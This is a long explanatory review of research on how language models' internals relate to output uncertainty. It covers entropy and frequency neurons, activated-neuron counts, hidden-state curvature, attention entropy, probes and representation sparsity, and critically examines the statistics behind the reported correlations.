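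Neuron 2378 slightly increases GPT-2 Small's loss when the model's prediction is right, but it prevents very large losses on the occasions when the model is confidently wrong. In one passage, the model gave a high probability to "otherapy" after "Mes", and the neuron reduced the loss from that mistake.

### Token frequency neurons

Stolfo and colleagues found a second kind of neuron, the token frequency neuron, which affects confidence by changing the logits directly. It raises or lowers each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency in the training text. This moves the output towards or away from the distribution of token frequencies, which is the same in every context. In Pythia 410M, whose training text is public, outputs with high entropy tended to be closer to that distribution.

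To measure how much of a neuron's effect worked this way, the researchers replaced its activation with its average and then restored the part of the logits that followed log-frequency. This part accounted for about 60% of the effect in the neurons they selected in GPT-2 Small and Pythia 1B.

One of these neurons, number 417 in Pythia 410M's last layer, suppresses common tokens and promotes rare ones. On ordinary text, this moves the output closer to the token frequency distribution, because the model tends to give common tokens more probability than their frequency warrants. Suppose there are only two tokens, and the common one makes up 73% of all text. If the model gives it a probability of 0.88, lowering its logit by 1 reduces its probability to 0.73 and raises entropy from 0.365 to 0.582.

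If the model favours the rare token instead, with a probability of 0.73, the same change raises that probability to 0.88 and lowers entropy from 0.582 to 0.365. This may explain why Stolfo and colleagues also found that capping neuron 417 raised entropy on repeated sequences, which implies that the neuron had been lowering it there. Unlike a uniform shrinking of the logits, a change based on frequency can also alter which token is most probable.

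### Later tests of the mechanism

If entropy neurons work through the normalisation, removing it should disable them. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) removed it from GPT-2 in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*. They replaced the varying divisor in each normalisation step with a constant, one step at a time, and trained the model a little more after each replacement. Replacing the activation of any of the three strongest entropy neurons with its average increased the loss in the original GPT-2 Medium but had no effect in the version without normalisation.

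That version also had a lower average entropy, 2.53 compared with 2.86, and its confidence matched its accuracy less well. Disabling the entropy neurons may explain part of this change, but Baroni and colleagues thought the change was too large for that to be the only cause. The extra training also matters, because it weakened the same neurons in a comparison model that kept its normalisation.

In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) tested five models of up to 8 billion parameters, including Llama-3-8B, on prompts that contradict what the model has learned. One such prompt contains the false statement that Paris is the capital of Italy, followed by "Paris is the capital of" for the model to complete. They replaced each entropy neuron's activation with its average. Among prompts where Phi-1.5 had originally given neither the learned answer nor the one in the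 prompt, 2.5% switched to the one in the prompt, compared with 0.3% when they did the same to random sets of neurons. Among prompts where it had originally given the learned answer, only 0.4% switched to the one in the prompt, compared with 0.2% for random sets.

These effects are small, but they show that entropy neurons don't only rescale the logits. The program always chose the most probable token, and rescaling alone can't change which token that is. The evidence is weaker for some models. In Phi-1.5, Llama-3-8B and GPT-2, removing the entropy neurons changed more answers than removing about 99% of the random sets did, but this fell to 91% for Mistral-7B and 92.5% for Pythia-1.4B.

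### Base models and post-trained models

Post-training teaches a base model to follow instructions after its initial training on text, and often changes how confident the model is. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) concluded that entropy neurons can't explain this change. To find these neurons in base and post-trained versions of Llama and Mistral models, they took the quarter of last-layer neurons with the largest output weights and selected the ten with the most even effect on the logits. The selections overlapped heavily between versions, and the shared neurons had similar weights.

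This is good evidence that post-training did not create a new set of entropy neurons with large weights. It is weaker evidence that the existing ones play no part, because the comparison covers their output weights and not their activations. A neuron with unchanged output weights will still affect entropy differently if post-training makes it more active. Du and colleagues may also have missed some relevant neurons, because they considered only those with large output weights, and Tighidet and colleagues found that in Llama-3-8B, the neurons that write mostly to ignored directions have smaller output weights than other neurons.

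### The consensus neurons of GPT-2 Small

*Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) gives a different account of GPT-2 Small's last layer. Seven of its 3,072 neurons, which Balogh calls consensus neurons, are each active on 79% to 91% of tokens in Wikipedia text, and each responds to a different language feature, such as lists or dates. The model tends to be more confident when more of them are active. Before the last feed-forward block, the most probable token has an average probability of 0.057 when none of the seven is active and 0.249 when all are.

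The block's effect on the probability of the correct next token also depends on how many consensus neurons are active. The block raises that probability by 0.187 on average when none are active and lowers it by 0.020 when all seven are. The effect turns negative between four and five active neurons. Even with all seven active, though, the block improves accuracy, moving the correct token into first place more often than out of it.

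Balogh also describes 20 neurons that handle less predictable tokens. Four of them (584, 2123, 2378 and 2910) are among the six entropy neurons that Stolfo and colleagues studied in the same layer. Balogh interprets the neurons by the tokens they promote or suppress. Neurons 2123 and 2910 belong to a core group of five that pushes the output towards common words such as "the" and "and", while 584 and 2378 suppress wrong candidates.

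The core group accounts for 54% of the size of the 20 neurons' output, but removing it raises perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) by only 0.2%. Balogh attributes this small effect to the hidden state already containing most of what the group adds. If much of the output goes in directions that the unembedding ignores, that would also help explain it.

Average perplexity is an insensitive test for neurons that regulate confidence, because a higher loss on some tokens cancels a lower loss on others. Stolfo and colleagues avoided this by averaging the absolute changes in loss. Balogh did not measure entropy, so the results don't show which interpretation of the four neurons is better. Balogh's results also come from one small model.

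### Different causes of the same entropy

The flattened distribution in the first example has a clear favourite and an entropy of 1.11. A distribution that gives three tokens almost a third of the probability each, and the fourth only 0.002, has the same entropy. Their self-certainty differs, at 0.28 for the first and 0.99 for the second.

In other cases, no score computed from the probabilities can show whether an entropy neuron is active. Suppose the rest of the model produces the hidden state (1, 1, 1, 1.5), and an entropy neuron adds 1.5 to the ignored fourth entry, making it (1, 1, 1, 3). In another context, the rest of the model produces (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 1.5) and the neuron is inactive. The second state is exactly half the first, so normalisation makes them identical, and both give the same probabilities and scores.

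In the first context, the neuron has weakened a strong preference among the tokens, whereas in the second the preference was weak to begin with. The neuron's activation would distinguish the two, as would the hidden state's length before normalisation. Repeated text in GPT-2 Small resembles the first context. The induction heads strongly favour the copied token, neuron 2378 weakens that preference, and entropy measures only the combined result.

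## The number of activated neurons and its correlation with the scores

Entropy neurons are a few units near the output. Chen and colleagues compared the scores with activity across the whole network by counting how many different neurons contribute strongly to the tokens in a stretch of text. Stretches with a higher count tended to have higher entropy and lower self-certainty.

### A neuron's contribution to a token

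The count relies on a formula from Cao, Ying and colleagues (2025), in *Model Utility Law*, who used it to estimate how much of a model's capacity a task takes up. For neuron i and the token y that the model produces, it is

contribution = aᵢ (wᵢ · u_y)

Here aᵢ is the neuron's activation just before the model produces the token y, wᵢ is the direction the neuron adds to the hidden state, and u_y is the token's vector in the unembedding matrix. The inner product wᵢ · u_y is how much one unit of activation adds to the token's logit.

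The same activation can contribute positively to one token and negatively to another. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2 and a direction of (0.5, −1). If the model produces a token with the vector (3, 1), the inner product is 0.5 and the contribution is 1. If it produces a token with the vector (1, 3), the inner product is −2.5 and the contribution is −5.

The formula leaves out the final normalisation. This matters little for ranking neurons on a single token because they all share the same divisor, although the learned weights could change the order somewhat. The formula also measures only a neuron's direct effect on the logit. A neuron in an early layer may mainly change what later neurons do, and the formula does not count that effect.

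In the formula as Chen and colleagues write it, the activation is only the output of the gate's smooth function and omits the other factor that a SwiGLU block multiplies it by. That factor can be negative or close to zero, so a neuron with a large contribution under the formula may lower the token's logit or hardly change it.

This measure barely detects entropy neurons, because they write in directions that have an inner product close to zero with every token's unembedding vector. The entropy neuron in the earlier four-token example nearly doubled the entropy, but its measured contribution to every token would be zero.

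The formula picks out neurons that matter for a task. Cao and colleagues switched off the neurons with the highest contributions in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and accuracy fell much faster than when they switched off the same number of randomly chosen neurons. Switching off neurons selected on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, sharply reduced accuracy on those problems but reduced accuracy on ARC, a set of science questions, much more gradually.

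### From contributions to a count

For each token, Chen and colleagues keep the 64 neurons with the highest contributions in every layer. In Qwen3-4B, that leaves 2,304 neurons across the 36 layers. They then keep the 500 highest of these, or about one in 700 of the model's neurons. The limit of 64 per layer is meant to save computation, but it also means the 500 must come from at least eight layers.

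The next step is to divide the response into chunks, 32 tokens long in the experiments, and collect every neuron that passed the threshold on at least one token in each chunk. These neurons form the chunk's activated-neuron set, and the size of that set is the activated-neuron count. A neuron that passes on 20 of the 32 tokens counts once.

If only neurons A, B and C passed on the first token, A, B and D on the second, and A, E and F on the last, the set would have six members.

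The set for a whole response is the union of its chunks' sets. This union does not depend on chunk length, because the threshold applies to each token separately.

### What the count measures

The count doesn't show how many neurons are active at once. About 500 pass on every token by definition, whether the contributions on that token are large or small. What varies is how much the group of 500 changes from one token to the next:

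| Neurons that pass on the 32 tokens of a chunk | Count | Average number of tokens on which each counted neuron passes |
|---|---|---|
| The same 500 on every token | 500 | 32 |
| 400 on every token, 100 new each time | 3,600 | 4.4 |
| 250 on every token, 250 new each time | 8,250 | 1.9 |
| 500 new each time | 16,000 | 1 |

The last column follows from the total number of passes. Since 500 neurons pass on each of 32 tokens, the neurons in the set have 16,000 passes between them.

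A high count therefore means high turnover. Some of that turnover must come from the text, because the contribution formula includes the vector of the token produced. When a token repeats, the same inner products apply, which favours many of the same neurons. A chunk that repeats a few tokens should have a lower count than one with 32 different tokens, even if the model processes both in much the same way.

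The number of neurons activated over a whole response can only stay the same or rise as the model adds tokens, so longer responses will tend to have higher counts. This complicates comparisons between complete responses.

### The correlation and its missing size

Chen and colleagues tested the correlation on Qwen3-4B-Think, a version of Qwen3-4B that reasons at length before answering. They generated 64 responses to each of the 30 AIME 2024 problems and computed the activated-neuron count, mean entropy and mean self-certainty for every chunk. The count correlated positively with entropy and negatively with self-certainty, both significantly (p < 0.05).

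They didn't give a correlation coefficient for either, and there is none in the abstract of the version that the machine-learning conference ICML accepted in 2026. The coefficient would show how much of the variation in the count a score captures, which would be 9% if r were 0.3 and 81% if r were 0.9.

A p-value can't replace the correlation coefficient. It is the probability of finding a correlation at least as strong as the one observed if the two quantities were unrelated. For a given correlation, it shrinks as the number of observations grows, so with enough observations even a negligible correlation is statistically significant.

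This experiment can supply a great many observations. Across the AIME problems of 2024 and 2025, 64 responses per problem came to 55.2 million tokens, or about 14,400 per response. At that length, the 2024 problems alone would yield about 860,000 chunks. The weakest correlation that reaches p < 0.05 depends on how many of them are independent:

| Number of independent observations | Weakest significant correlation | Share of variation explained |
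|---|---|---|
| 30 (one per problem) | 0.361 | 13% |
| 1,920 (one per response) | 0.045 | 0.2% |
| 860,000 (one per chunk) | 0.002 | Less than 0.001% |

Chunks from the same response are not independent, because neighbouring chunks often deal with the same step of the solution in similar words. Responses to the same problem also share its subject. The effective number of observations is therefore between the extremes in the table. If the p-value was calculated by treating every chunk as independent, it is too low. Even a low p-value is compatible with a correlation too weak to matter.

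### What else could produce the correlation

Difficulty could raise both quantities. Suppose that the chunks for an easy problem and a hard one have these values, with one chunk for every combination of count and entropy in a row:

| | Counts | Entropies | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy problem, four chunks | 6,000 and 7,000 | 0.2 and 0.3 | 0 |
| Hard problem, four chunks | 8,000 and 9,000 | 0.4 and 0.5 | 0 |
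| All eight chunks together | 6,000 to 9,000 | 0.2 to 0.5 | 0.8 |

Across the two problems together, a chunk's entropy correlates strongly with its number of activated neurons, because entropy indicates which problem the chunk came from. Within either problem, entropy doesn't help to predict that number.

The kind of text is another likely cause, since models predict digits with much more certainty than words. For Qwen3-8B, a close relative of the model in the correlation test, Zhou and colleagues measured a mean entropy of 0.030 nats for digits and 0.464 for ordinary words, and a mean self-certainty of 23.0 for digits and 13.0 for words.

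Qwen3's tokeniser splits numbers into single digits, so a chunk full of arithmetic repeats a few tokens many times. Such a chunk will have low entropy and high self-certainty, and it will probably activate fewer neurons, because repeated tokens tend to activate the same ones. A chunk of varied prose will probably have higher entropy, lower self-certainty and more activated neurons. A response that alternates between explanation and calculation could therefore produce both reported correlations, even if entropy and the number of activated neurons were unrelated within each kind of text.

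A chunk's position in the response may also affect the correlation. *ERR+* (2026) tracks the running average of entropy through two responses to one AIME 2024 problem. The average fell steadily after an initial period of exploration in the correct response but stayed high in the incorrect one. If neuron turnover also falls when a model stops exploring and starts writing out its solution, early and late chunks would differ in both entropy and the number of activated neurons.

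Researchers could check for these causes by calculating the correlation separately for each problem, among chunks at similar positions and with similar proportions of words and digits. Chen and colleagues did not report such a breakdown. The overall correlation would still hold if it had a shared cause, and entropy could still give a rough estimate of the count. But that estimate would depend on differences between hard and easy problems or between wordy and less wordy passages, so it might fail when someone compares responses to the same question.

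### Does the set determine the score?

Chen and colleagues drew a stronger conclusion from the correlation, namely that the set of activated neurons contains the information needed to compute the scores, at least approximately. The test used only the set's size. Because the set determines its size, a real correlation would mean that the set carries some information about entropy, but it could be only a small amount.

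The set of activated neurons doesn't always determine entropy exactly. In the four-token example, suppose the entropy neuron is in the last layer, so it can't affect any other neuron, and the model produces the same token with and without it. Every other neuron's contribution stays the same, and the entropy neuron's own contribution is zero either way. The set of activated neurons is therefore the same in both cases, but entropy is 0.595 in one and 1.110 in the other.

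The full activations determine the score, but the set of activated neurons contains much less information. For each token, it includes about 500 neurons but not their activation values, and the set for a complete chunk doesn't show which neurons activated on which token.

A direct test would predict entropy from which neurons are in the set. Researchers could give a regression one input per neuron, equal to 1 if the neuron is in the chunk's set and 0 if it isn't. They would train it on the chunks from some of the problems and measure how well it predicts entropy on the rest. The split should be by problem because the set probably reflects the subject of the text. A regression trained on other responses to the same problem could use the subject to predict that problem's typical entropy.

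The result would need to be compared with two regressions. One, given only the number of activated neurons, would show whether it helps to know which neurons are activated. The other, given only the chunk's tokens, would show whether the neurons add any information beyond the text. Chen and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they could not examine every pattern of activated neurons and its relation to the scores, and they leave further combinations to future work.

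### Correct responses have lower counts in mathematics

Using the same model and problems, Chen and colleagues also found that correct responses activated far fewer neurons than incorrect ones. Length could explain this if the incorrect responses were longer, so they also compared responses at the same token position. Correct responses still activated fewer neurons throughout. They attribute the difference to incorrect responses changing strategy repeatedly, which activates new neurons each time.

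Matching the token position doesn't control for difficulty. Most correct responses come from easier problems, so a pooled comparison may partly compare easy problems with hard ones. Choosing among responses to the same problem avoids this. For each problem, Chen and colleagues picked the response with the fewest activated neurons out of 64. They did this first with counts from complete responses, then with counts from only the first 32 tokens. In the second case, they completed only the chosen response.

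The table shows the chosen responses' accuracy minus the average accuracy of all 64, in percentage points. HumanEval and MBPP contain short programming tasks, and LiveCodeBench contains harder ones from programming contests.

| Model and part of the response counted | AIME 2024 and 2025 | GPQA | HumanEval | LiveCodeBench | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Think, complete | +10.4 | +0.4 | −3.3 | −3.8 | −0.8 |
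| Qwen3-4B-Think, first 32 tokens | +5.4 | +1.4 | −0.7 | +7.2 | −0.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B, complete | +4.4 | +3.0 | −1.9 | +0.8 | −4.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B, first 32 tokens | +6.1 | 0.0 | +1.8 | −2.4 | −2.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, complete | +10.0 | +1.4 | +0.7 | −3.0 | −0.4 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, first 32 tokens | +10.0 | +3.9 | +2.5 | +0.6 | +2.1 |

On the AIME problems, choosing the answer with the fewest activated neurons beat the average for every model, but when the neurons were counted over the complete response, it never beat a majority vote over all 64 answers. The gains on the science questions were smaller. On code, choosing the answer with the lowest count over the complete response did worse than the average in seven of nine cases.

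The results for the first 32 tokens are the most informative, because every response to a question then has the same number of tokens. Neither length nor difficulty can explain the gains on AIME, but chance might explain some of them. The two years together have only 60 problems, so picking one response per problem at random would give results with a standard deviation of up to about six points. A gain of 5.4 points for a single model is weak evidence, but gains of 5.4, 6.1 and 10.0 points for three models are harder to attribute to chance.

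If the effect is real, the count of activated neurons may capture something that a score misses. Zhou and colleagues found that their logit-gap score, computed over only the first 1,000 tokens, ranked responses to the same question no better than chance. However, their score and most of their models differed from those in the neuron-count study, and neither group tested a score and the count on the same openings.

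The code results are noisy. For Qwen3-4B-Think on LiveCodeBench, Chen and colleagues give the average of all 64 responses as 61.9% in one table and 58.7% in another, so differences of two or three points mean little. In mathematics and science, responses with the lowest count were clearly better than those with the highest, but on code the gap was again smaller and sometimes reversed.

Chen and colleagues suggest that code is different because a task has many valid solutions and may require knowledge of several languages and libraries, so writing a correct program can require a wide range of neurons. Differences in the text could also contribute, since a program that handles more special cases is more likely to be correct and contains more varied tokens.

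### The threshold affects the result

Cao and colleagues had earlier compared the share of neurons that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct activated in equal numbers of correct and incorrect responses, and found no significant difference. They also found no significant difference between long and short samples, and no clear trend with difficulty.

Different thresholds may explain part of the disagreement. Cao and colleagues set one threshold per layer for the whole response and kept only the top thousandth of neurons, so a token with unusually large contributions can supply many neurons while another supplies none. Chen and colleagues' method takes about 500 neurons from every token. Cao and colleagues also combined the neurons from many responses before counting, which would obscure differences between individual responses.

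Chen and colleagues' own tests also suggest that the threshold matters. Correct and incorrect responses overlapped most when only the neurons with the 2,000 highest contributions in a response were kept. They overlapped less with a limit of 200,000 and least with no limit. The difference between correct and incorrect responses therefore seems to depend on neurons whose contributions are high for one token but modest compared with the rest of the response.

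Comparing different models gives yet another pattern. Cao and colleagues found that more capable models tended to activate a smaller share of their neurons on a fixed set of tasks. Their fitted curve is

share activated = 26.05 − 3.53 ln(accuracy)

with both quantities in percent. It predicts a share of about 12.2% at 50% accuracy and 9.8% at 100%. A relation between models doesn't imply the same relation between one model's responses, and in their data the latter was absent.

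### A re-check on MMLU-Pro

In a July 2026 experiment on a broader set of questions, Chen, Chen and colleagues found that a model activated fewer neurons when it answered correctly (*Neuron-Aware Active Few-Shot Learning for LLMs*, 2026). They used MMLU-Pro, which has 12,034 multiple-choice questions from 14 fields, usually with ten options. They asked each question individually and recorded whether the answer was right and how many distinct neurons the model activated while producing it.

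Incorrect answers had significantly higher counts of activated neurons (t = −3.57, p < 0.001). The researchers then sorted the questions into ten bins by count. Accuracy generally fell as the count rose, with a fitted slope of −0.0165. If that is the change per bin, the fitted line drops by about 15 percentage points from the lowest bin to the highest.

This result supports the link between low counts and correct answers outside competition mathematics, with a somewhat different threshold. The program first selected the 2,000 neurons with the highest raw activations in each layer, then ranked them by contribution. But the experiment compared answers to different questions, with no reported control for difficulty or length. Hard questions might produce both more errors and higher counts. The result therefore suggests that the count can help identify questions a model is likely to get wrong,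 but doesn't show that it can help choose among several answers to the same question.

The method was meant to choose which questions people should label with answers, so that the labelled questions could serve as worked examples in later prompts. In a test with 30 new questions, sets of five examples with higher counts of activated neurons led to better answers, with a correlation of 0.67 between count and relative accuracy. That figure comes from the averages of 20 bins, which smooth out most of the variation between individual sets, so the correlation for single sets would be weaker.

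The count was also less useful in smaller models. Chen, Chen and colleagues chose examples by the count and by how typical each example was, and varied how much weight the count had. At the 4-billion-parameter scale, average performance was best when the count had no weight. At the 8-billion scale, it was best when the two criteria had equal weight. The researchers suggest that the count is a noisier signal in smaller models. The original correlation test used one of the smaller models, Qwen3-4B-Think.

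### Whether the count adds to the scores

The scores also differ between correct and incorrect responses, so the number of activated neurons may give the same information. Legrand and colleagues found that correct chains of reasoning had higher self-certainty than incorrect ones in all the models they tested, with the gap appearing within about the first 20 steps. Incorrect chains often ran to the maximum length while their self-certainty steadily fell. Falling self-certainty and a rising neuron count could both reflect the same unproductive search.

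Partial correlation can separate the two possibilities. It measures the relation between two quantities after removing what a third explains in each. For the count c, correctness y and entropy s, it is

r(c, y given s) = (r_cy − r_cs r_sy) / √((1 − r_cs²)(1 − r_sy²))

Suppose entropy has a correlation of 0.6 with the count and −0.4 with correctness. Their product is −0.24. If the count's correlation with correctness is also −0.24, the numerator of the partial correlation is zero, and the count adds nothing to a linear prediction of correctness from entropy. If the count's correlation with correctness is −0.5 instead, the partial correlation is about −0.35, and the count improves the prediction.

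Chen and colleagues did not publish the coefficients needed to calculate this partial correlation. Even with them, a partial correlation pooled across problems could reflect differences in difficulty, so the calculation would have to use responses to the same question and count activated neurons over the same number of tokens.

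## Other activation measurements that track uncertainty

The correlation between entropy and the activated-neuron count could depend on how Chen and colleagues counted neurons. Other researchers have related uncertainty to different properties of the activations, such as the path of the hidden state from one token to the next, or how widely the model spreads its attention over the text. When each of these two properties is expressed as one number, its correlation with next-token entropy is below 0.2 in absolute value. A trained probe that uses a whole hidden state predicts entropy much better.

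### The curvature of the hidden-state path

At any given layer, each token of a text has a hidden state, and joining these points in order gives a path. King, Fedorenko and Hosseini (2026), in *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, tested whether models are less certain after the path bends sharply. They reasoned that the next point on a straight path is easier to extrapolate. If xₖ is the hidden state of token k, the step to the next token is vₖ = xₖ₊₁ − xₖ, and the curvature is the angle between two successive steps:

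cₖ = arccos( (vₖ · vₖ₊₁) / (‖vₖ‖ ‖vₖ₊₁‖) )

The double bars stand for a vector's length. A path through (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 0) and (2, 1) goes straight at the second point (an angle of 0°) and turns 90° at the third. King and colleagues averaged the three most recent angles, which depend on the last five hidden states.

They then fitted a linear regression to predict next-token entropy from this average and tested it with ten-fold cross-validation. In both GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B, the correlation between predicted and actual entropy peaked at about 0.15, near the middle layers where the path is straightest. Curvature thus explains only about 2% of the variation in entropy. In those layers, the length of the hidden states and the size of the steps predicted entropy less well.

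The relation between curvature and entropy arises from training. In Pythia-2.8B, curvature hardly predicted entropy until about 0.7% of the way through training, when the correlation rose sharply.

King and colleagues also changed the curvature directly. In a middle layer, they moved a token's hidden state by a fifth of the length of the local step, let the model finish its computation, and repeated this 300 times per token with different moves. Within the plane of the last two steps, moves that increased curvature tended to raise entropy. Moves in random directions, or in the directions along which hidden states generally vary most, had no reliable effect of this kind.

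This shows that entropy responds to changes along the path, but curvature may not be the cause. Moving a hidden state within that plane also changes its position, and the later layers could be responding to that instead. In the late layers of Pythia-2.8B, moves within the plane that increased curvature tended to lower entropy, but they also scrambled the order of the most probable tokens, so this result is hard to interpret.

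In a third experiment, they trained small models from scratch with a penalty on curvature. These models had slightly lower entropy than ordinary ones on all three test datasets. Models trained with a reward for curvature had higher entropy on two of the three.

### Attention entropy

Attention entropy applies the entropy formula to attention weights instead of token probabilities. When an attention block processes a token, each of its heads gives every visible position a weight, and these weights determine how much information the head takes from each position. A head's weights are never negative and add up to one. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Tokens Learn Alike*, averaged the weights over all the heads in one middle layer and computed

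attention entropy = −(Σⱼ aⱼ log aⱼ) / log N

where aⱼ is the average weight on position j and N is the number of visible positions. The result is 0 if all the weight is on one position and 1 if every position has the same weight. Dividing by log N prevents the value from rising merely because the text gets longer.

Attention tended to be spread slightly less widely when the model was more uncertain, although the reverse might be expected. Over 97,995 response tokens, attention entropy and next-token entropy had a correlation of −0.193, which leaves more than 96% of the variation unexplained. Li and colleagues point out that an uncertain step in a calculation may depend on only a few premises, while a predictable transition can draw on many earlier positions.

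Tokens with high next-token entropy also affect training differently from tokens with high attention entropy. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base by reinforcement learning on only some of the tokens in its responses. Training on the 20% with the highest next-token entropy gave an average accuracy of 34.4% on four mathematics benchmarks, the same as training on all tokens. Training on the 20% with the highest attention entropy gave 22.1%, because five of the eight runs collapsed.

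Averaging attention over heads can hide how focused each head is. If four heads each put all their weight on a different position, the average is spread evenly over four positions, even though each head attended to only one. The attention entropy of individual heads might therefore correlate with next-token entropy more strongly than the entropy of the average does, or in the opposite direction.

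### Probes that predict entropy

A probe can learn which features of a hidden state correlate with high entropy, whereas curvature and attention entropy are computed with fixed formulas. In *Hesitation Has a Geometry*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict only the model's own next-token entropy. They used hidden states from one intermediate layer of each model (layer 19 in two Qwen2.5-Math models and layer 13 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct).

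Each probe is a small neural network that maps a hidden state to a point in a 128-dimensional curved space. A formula called a readout turns the point into a single number, based either on its distance from the centre or on its position relative to a learned point on the boundary. The researchers trained each probe on solutions to 100 problems to give the higher number to whichever of two states had the higher entropy.

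On problems held out from training, the boundary readout correctly ordered 85% to 90% of pairs, and the centre readout 82% to 89%. Guessing would give 50%. In training, the ordering task used only pairs whose entropies differed by more than 0.3 nats. If the test also excluded pairs with nearly equal entropies, these figures are higher than they would be for all pairs.

A probe of the last hidden state could in principle predict entropy perfectly, because that state determines the probabilities. The result for an earlier layer is more informative because it shows that much of the information about how certain the model will be is present many blocks before the model computes its probabilities.

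However, even a perfect probe for entropy would not show how well entropy summarises the hidden state, since many different hidden states can have the same entropy.

Zhang and colleagues also used the probes to change the models' answers. Wherever entropy exceeded a threshold, they moved the hidden state in the direction the probe associated with confidence. With the boundary readout, accuracy on two mathematics datasets rose in five of the six combinations of model and dataset, by up to 1.8 percentage points. This is some evidence that the probes find directions that affect the model's output. But the effect also depended on the shape of the probe's space, since the same readout lowered the smallest model's accuracy when they replaced the curved space with a flat one.

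### Probes for human uncertainty

Hidden states also contain information about how uncertain people are. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (Moore, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) used 421 general-knowledge questions that older adults had answered by choosing one of four options. It measured human uncertainty as the entropy of these choices, which rises as people disagree more.

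They then gave the questions to 30 language models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. Output-based scores such as entropy correlated weakly to moderately with human uncertainty. The researchers also trained a linear regression probe at every layer to predict human uncertainty from the activations at the prompt's last token, and tested it on held-out questions. The best layer's probe usually had a substantially higher correlation than the best output-based score. In what Moore and colleagues call an extreme example, the probe of one Gemma model reached a correlation of about 0.6, compared with 0.32 for the best output-based score, which means they accounted for about 36% and 10% of the variation in human uncertainty.

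The comparison favours the probes because they were trained on human answers, whereas the scores are fixed formulas. The probe's figure is also an ordinary correlation, while the score's is a Spearman correlation, which uses only the order of the values. A fairer comparison would train a second regression on all the scores together.

The probes might also predict human uncertainty without detecting any uncertainty in the model. For example, if older adults disagree more about computing than about geography, a probe could learn to recognise computing questions and predict high human uncertainty for all of them, even if the model's own uncertainty is low for every one. A third regression trained only on the text of the questions would show how much of the 0.6 comes from such clues.

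The probes predicted the distribution of people's answers better than they predicted people's average response time. Moore and colleagues treat the distribution as a measure of a group's uncertainty and the average response time as a measure of a typical individual's.

### Concentration of the last hidden state

Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*, studied how unevenly the size of a hidden state is distributed over its entries. They call a hidden state sparse if a few large entries dominate it. One of their main measures is top-k energy, which is the share of the sum of squares that comes from the k largest entries:

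top-k energy = (sum of the k largest hᵢ²) / (sum of all hᵢ²)

For example, if a hidden state has one entry of 3 and nine entries of 1, the squares of the entries add up to 18. The largest tenth of the entries is the single 3, which contributes 9 of that total, so the top-10% energy is 50%. It would be 10% if all ten entries were equal, and it is about 44% for a long list of random numbers from a normal distribution.

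Researchers measured the last hidden state at the end of the prompt, before the model starts its answer, and made the task harder in four ways. They used mathematics problems with higher difficulty grades, added wrong options to multiple-choice questions, supplied statements that contradict what the model has learned, and put more background text before a question. In each case, the last hidden state became sparser.

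Adding options gives particularly useful evidence because the question stays the same. Across 14 subjects, nearly every measure of sparsity rose when the number of options increased from 10 to 15, and again from 15 to 20. This test and the one with background text both lengthened the prompt, but length is unlikely to explain the whole effect. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, putting one random word before a question gave a top-10% energy of 82.0%, while a complete sentence on a related topic gave 67.2%.

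Some of the effects are small despite very low p-values. In Qwen2.5-3B, contradictory statements raised top-10% energy by about one percentage point, with a p-value below 2 × 10⁻²⁹.

Jin and colleagues explain the pattern by proposing that models learn during training to spread familiar inputs over many entries, while unfamiliar ones remain concentrated in a few. They tested this by training small models from scratch on artificial facts. In the largest, with 1.34 billion parameters, top-10% energy after 2,000 steps was 46.1% for facts from the training data, 46.4% for facts that the model had to infer, and 46.7% for the hardest inferences. This order fits their explanation, but the differences are tiny, and the smaller models did not consistently show the same order.

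### Strong correlations across averages, weak ones across cases

The strongest correlations come from MATH-500, a set of competition problems with five difficulty levels. For Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy had a correlation of −0.915 with top-10% energy and 0.897 with the mean absolute value of the entries, which falls as a state of a given length becomes sparser. A single answer is either right or wrong, so correlations this strong were almost certainly calculated from averages for the five levels. Both are only slightly larger in size than the 0.878 needed for p < 0.05 with five points.

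Correlations with difficulty on DeepMath-103K, a larger set of mathematics problems with finer difficulty grades, are much weaker:

| Model and layer | Difficulty and top-10% energy | Difficulty and average absolute entry |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, last layer | 0.130 | −0.076 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, last layer | 0.271 | −0.384 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, layer 8 | −0.089 | 0.027 |

In the last layer, top-10% energy explains 1.7% of the variation in difficulty for the larger model and 7.3% for the smaller one. In layer 8, the correlations have the opposite signs. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the changes can be "weak or noisy for individual samples" and become stable only after averaging.

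A small example shows how averaging can produce such a gap. Suppose there are three problems at each difficulty level, with these values of top-10% energy:

| Difficulty level | Three problems | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44%, 50%, 56% | 50% |
| 2 | 45%, 51%, 57% | 51% |
| 3 | 46%, 52%, 58% | 52% |
| 4 | 47%, 53%, 59% | 53% |
| 5 | 48%, 54%, 60% | 54% |

The averages rise by exactly one point per level, so their correlation with difficulty is 1. Across the 15 individual problems, the correlation is only 0.28, because problems at the same level differ in energy much more than the averages do. A problem with an energy of 56% could easily belong to level 1, and one with 48% to level 5.

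Averaging removes most of the differences within a level. Let B be the variance between the levels' true averages and W the variance within a level. If the true averages rise evenly with difficulty and each level has n problems, then approximately

r² across cases = B / (B + W)

r² across averages = B / (B + W/n)

MATH-500 has about 100 problems per level on average. With groups of that size (n = 100), a correlation of 0.13 across cases becomes about 0.80 across group averages, and 0.27 becomes about 0.94. A correlation of 0.915 across averages would typically correspond to only about 0.22 across cases. The results on the two datasets are therefore consistent with a similar, weak relation in both, although they also differ in the models and in whether they use accuracy or difficulty.

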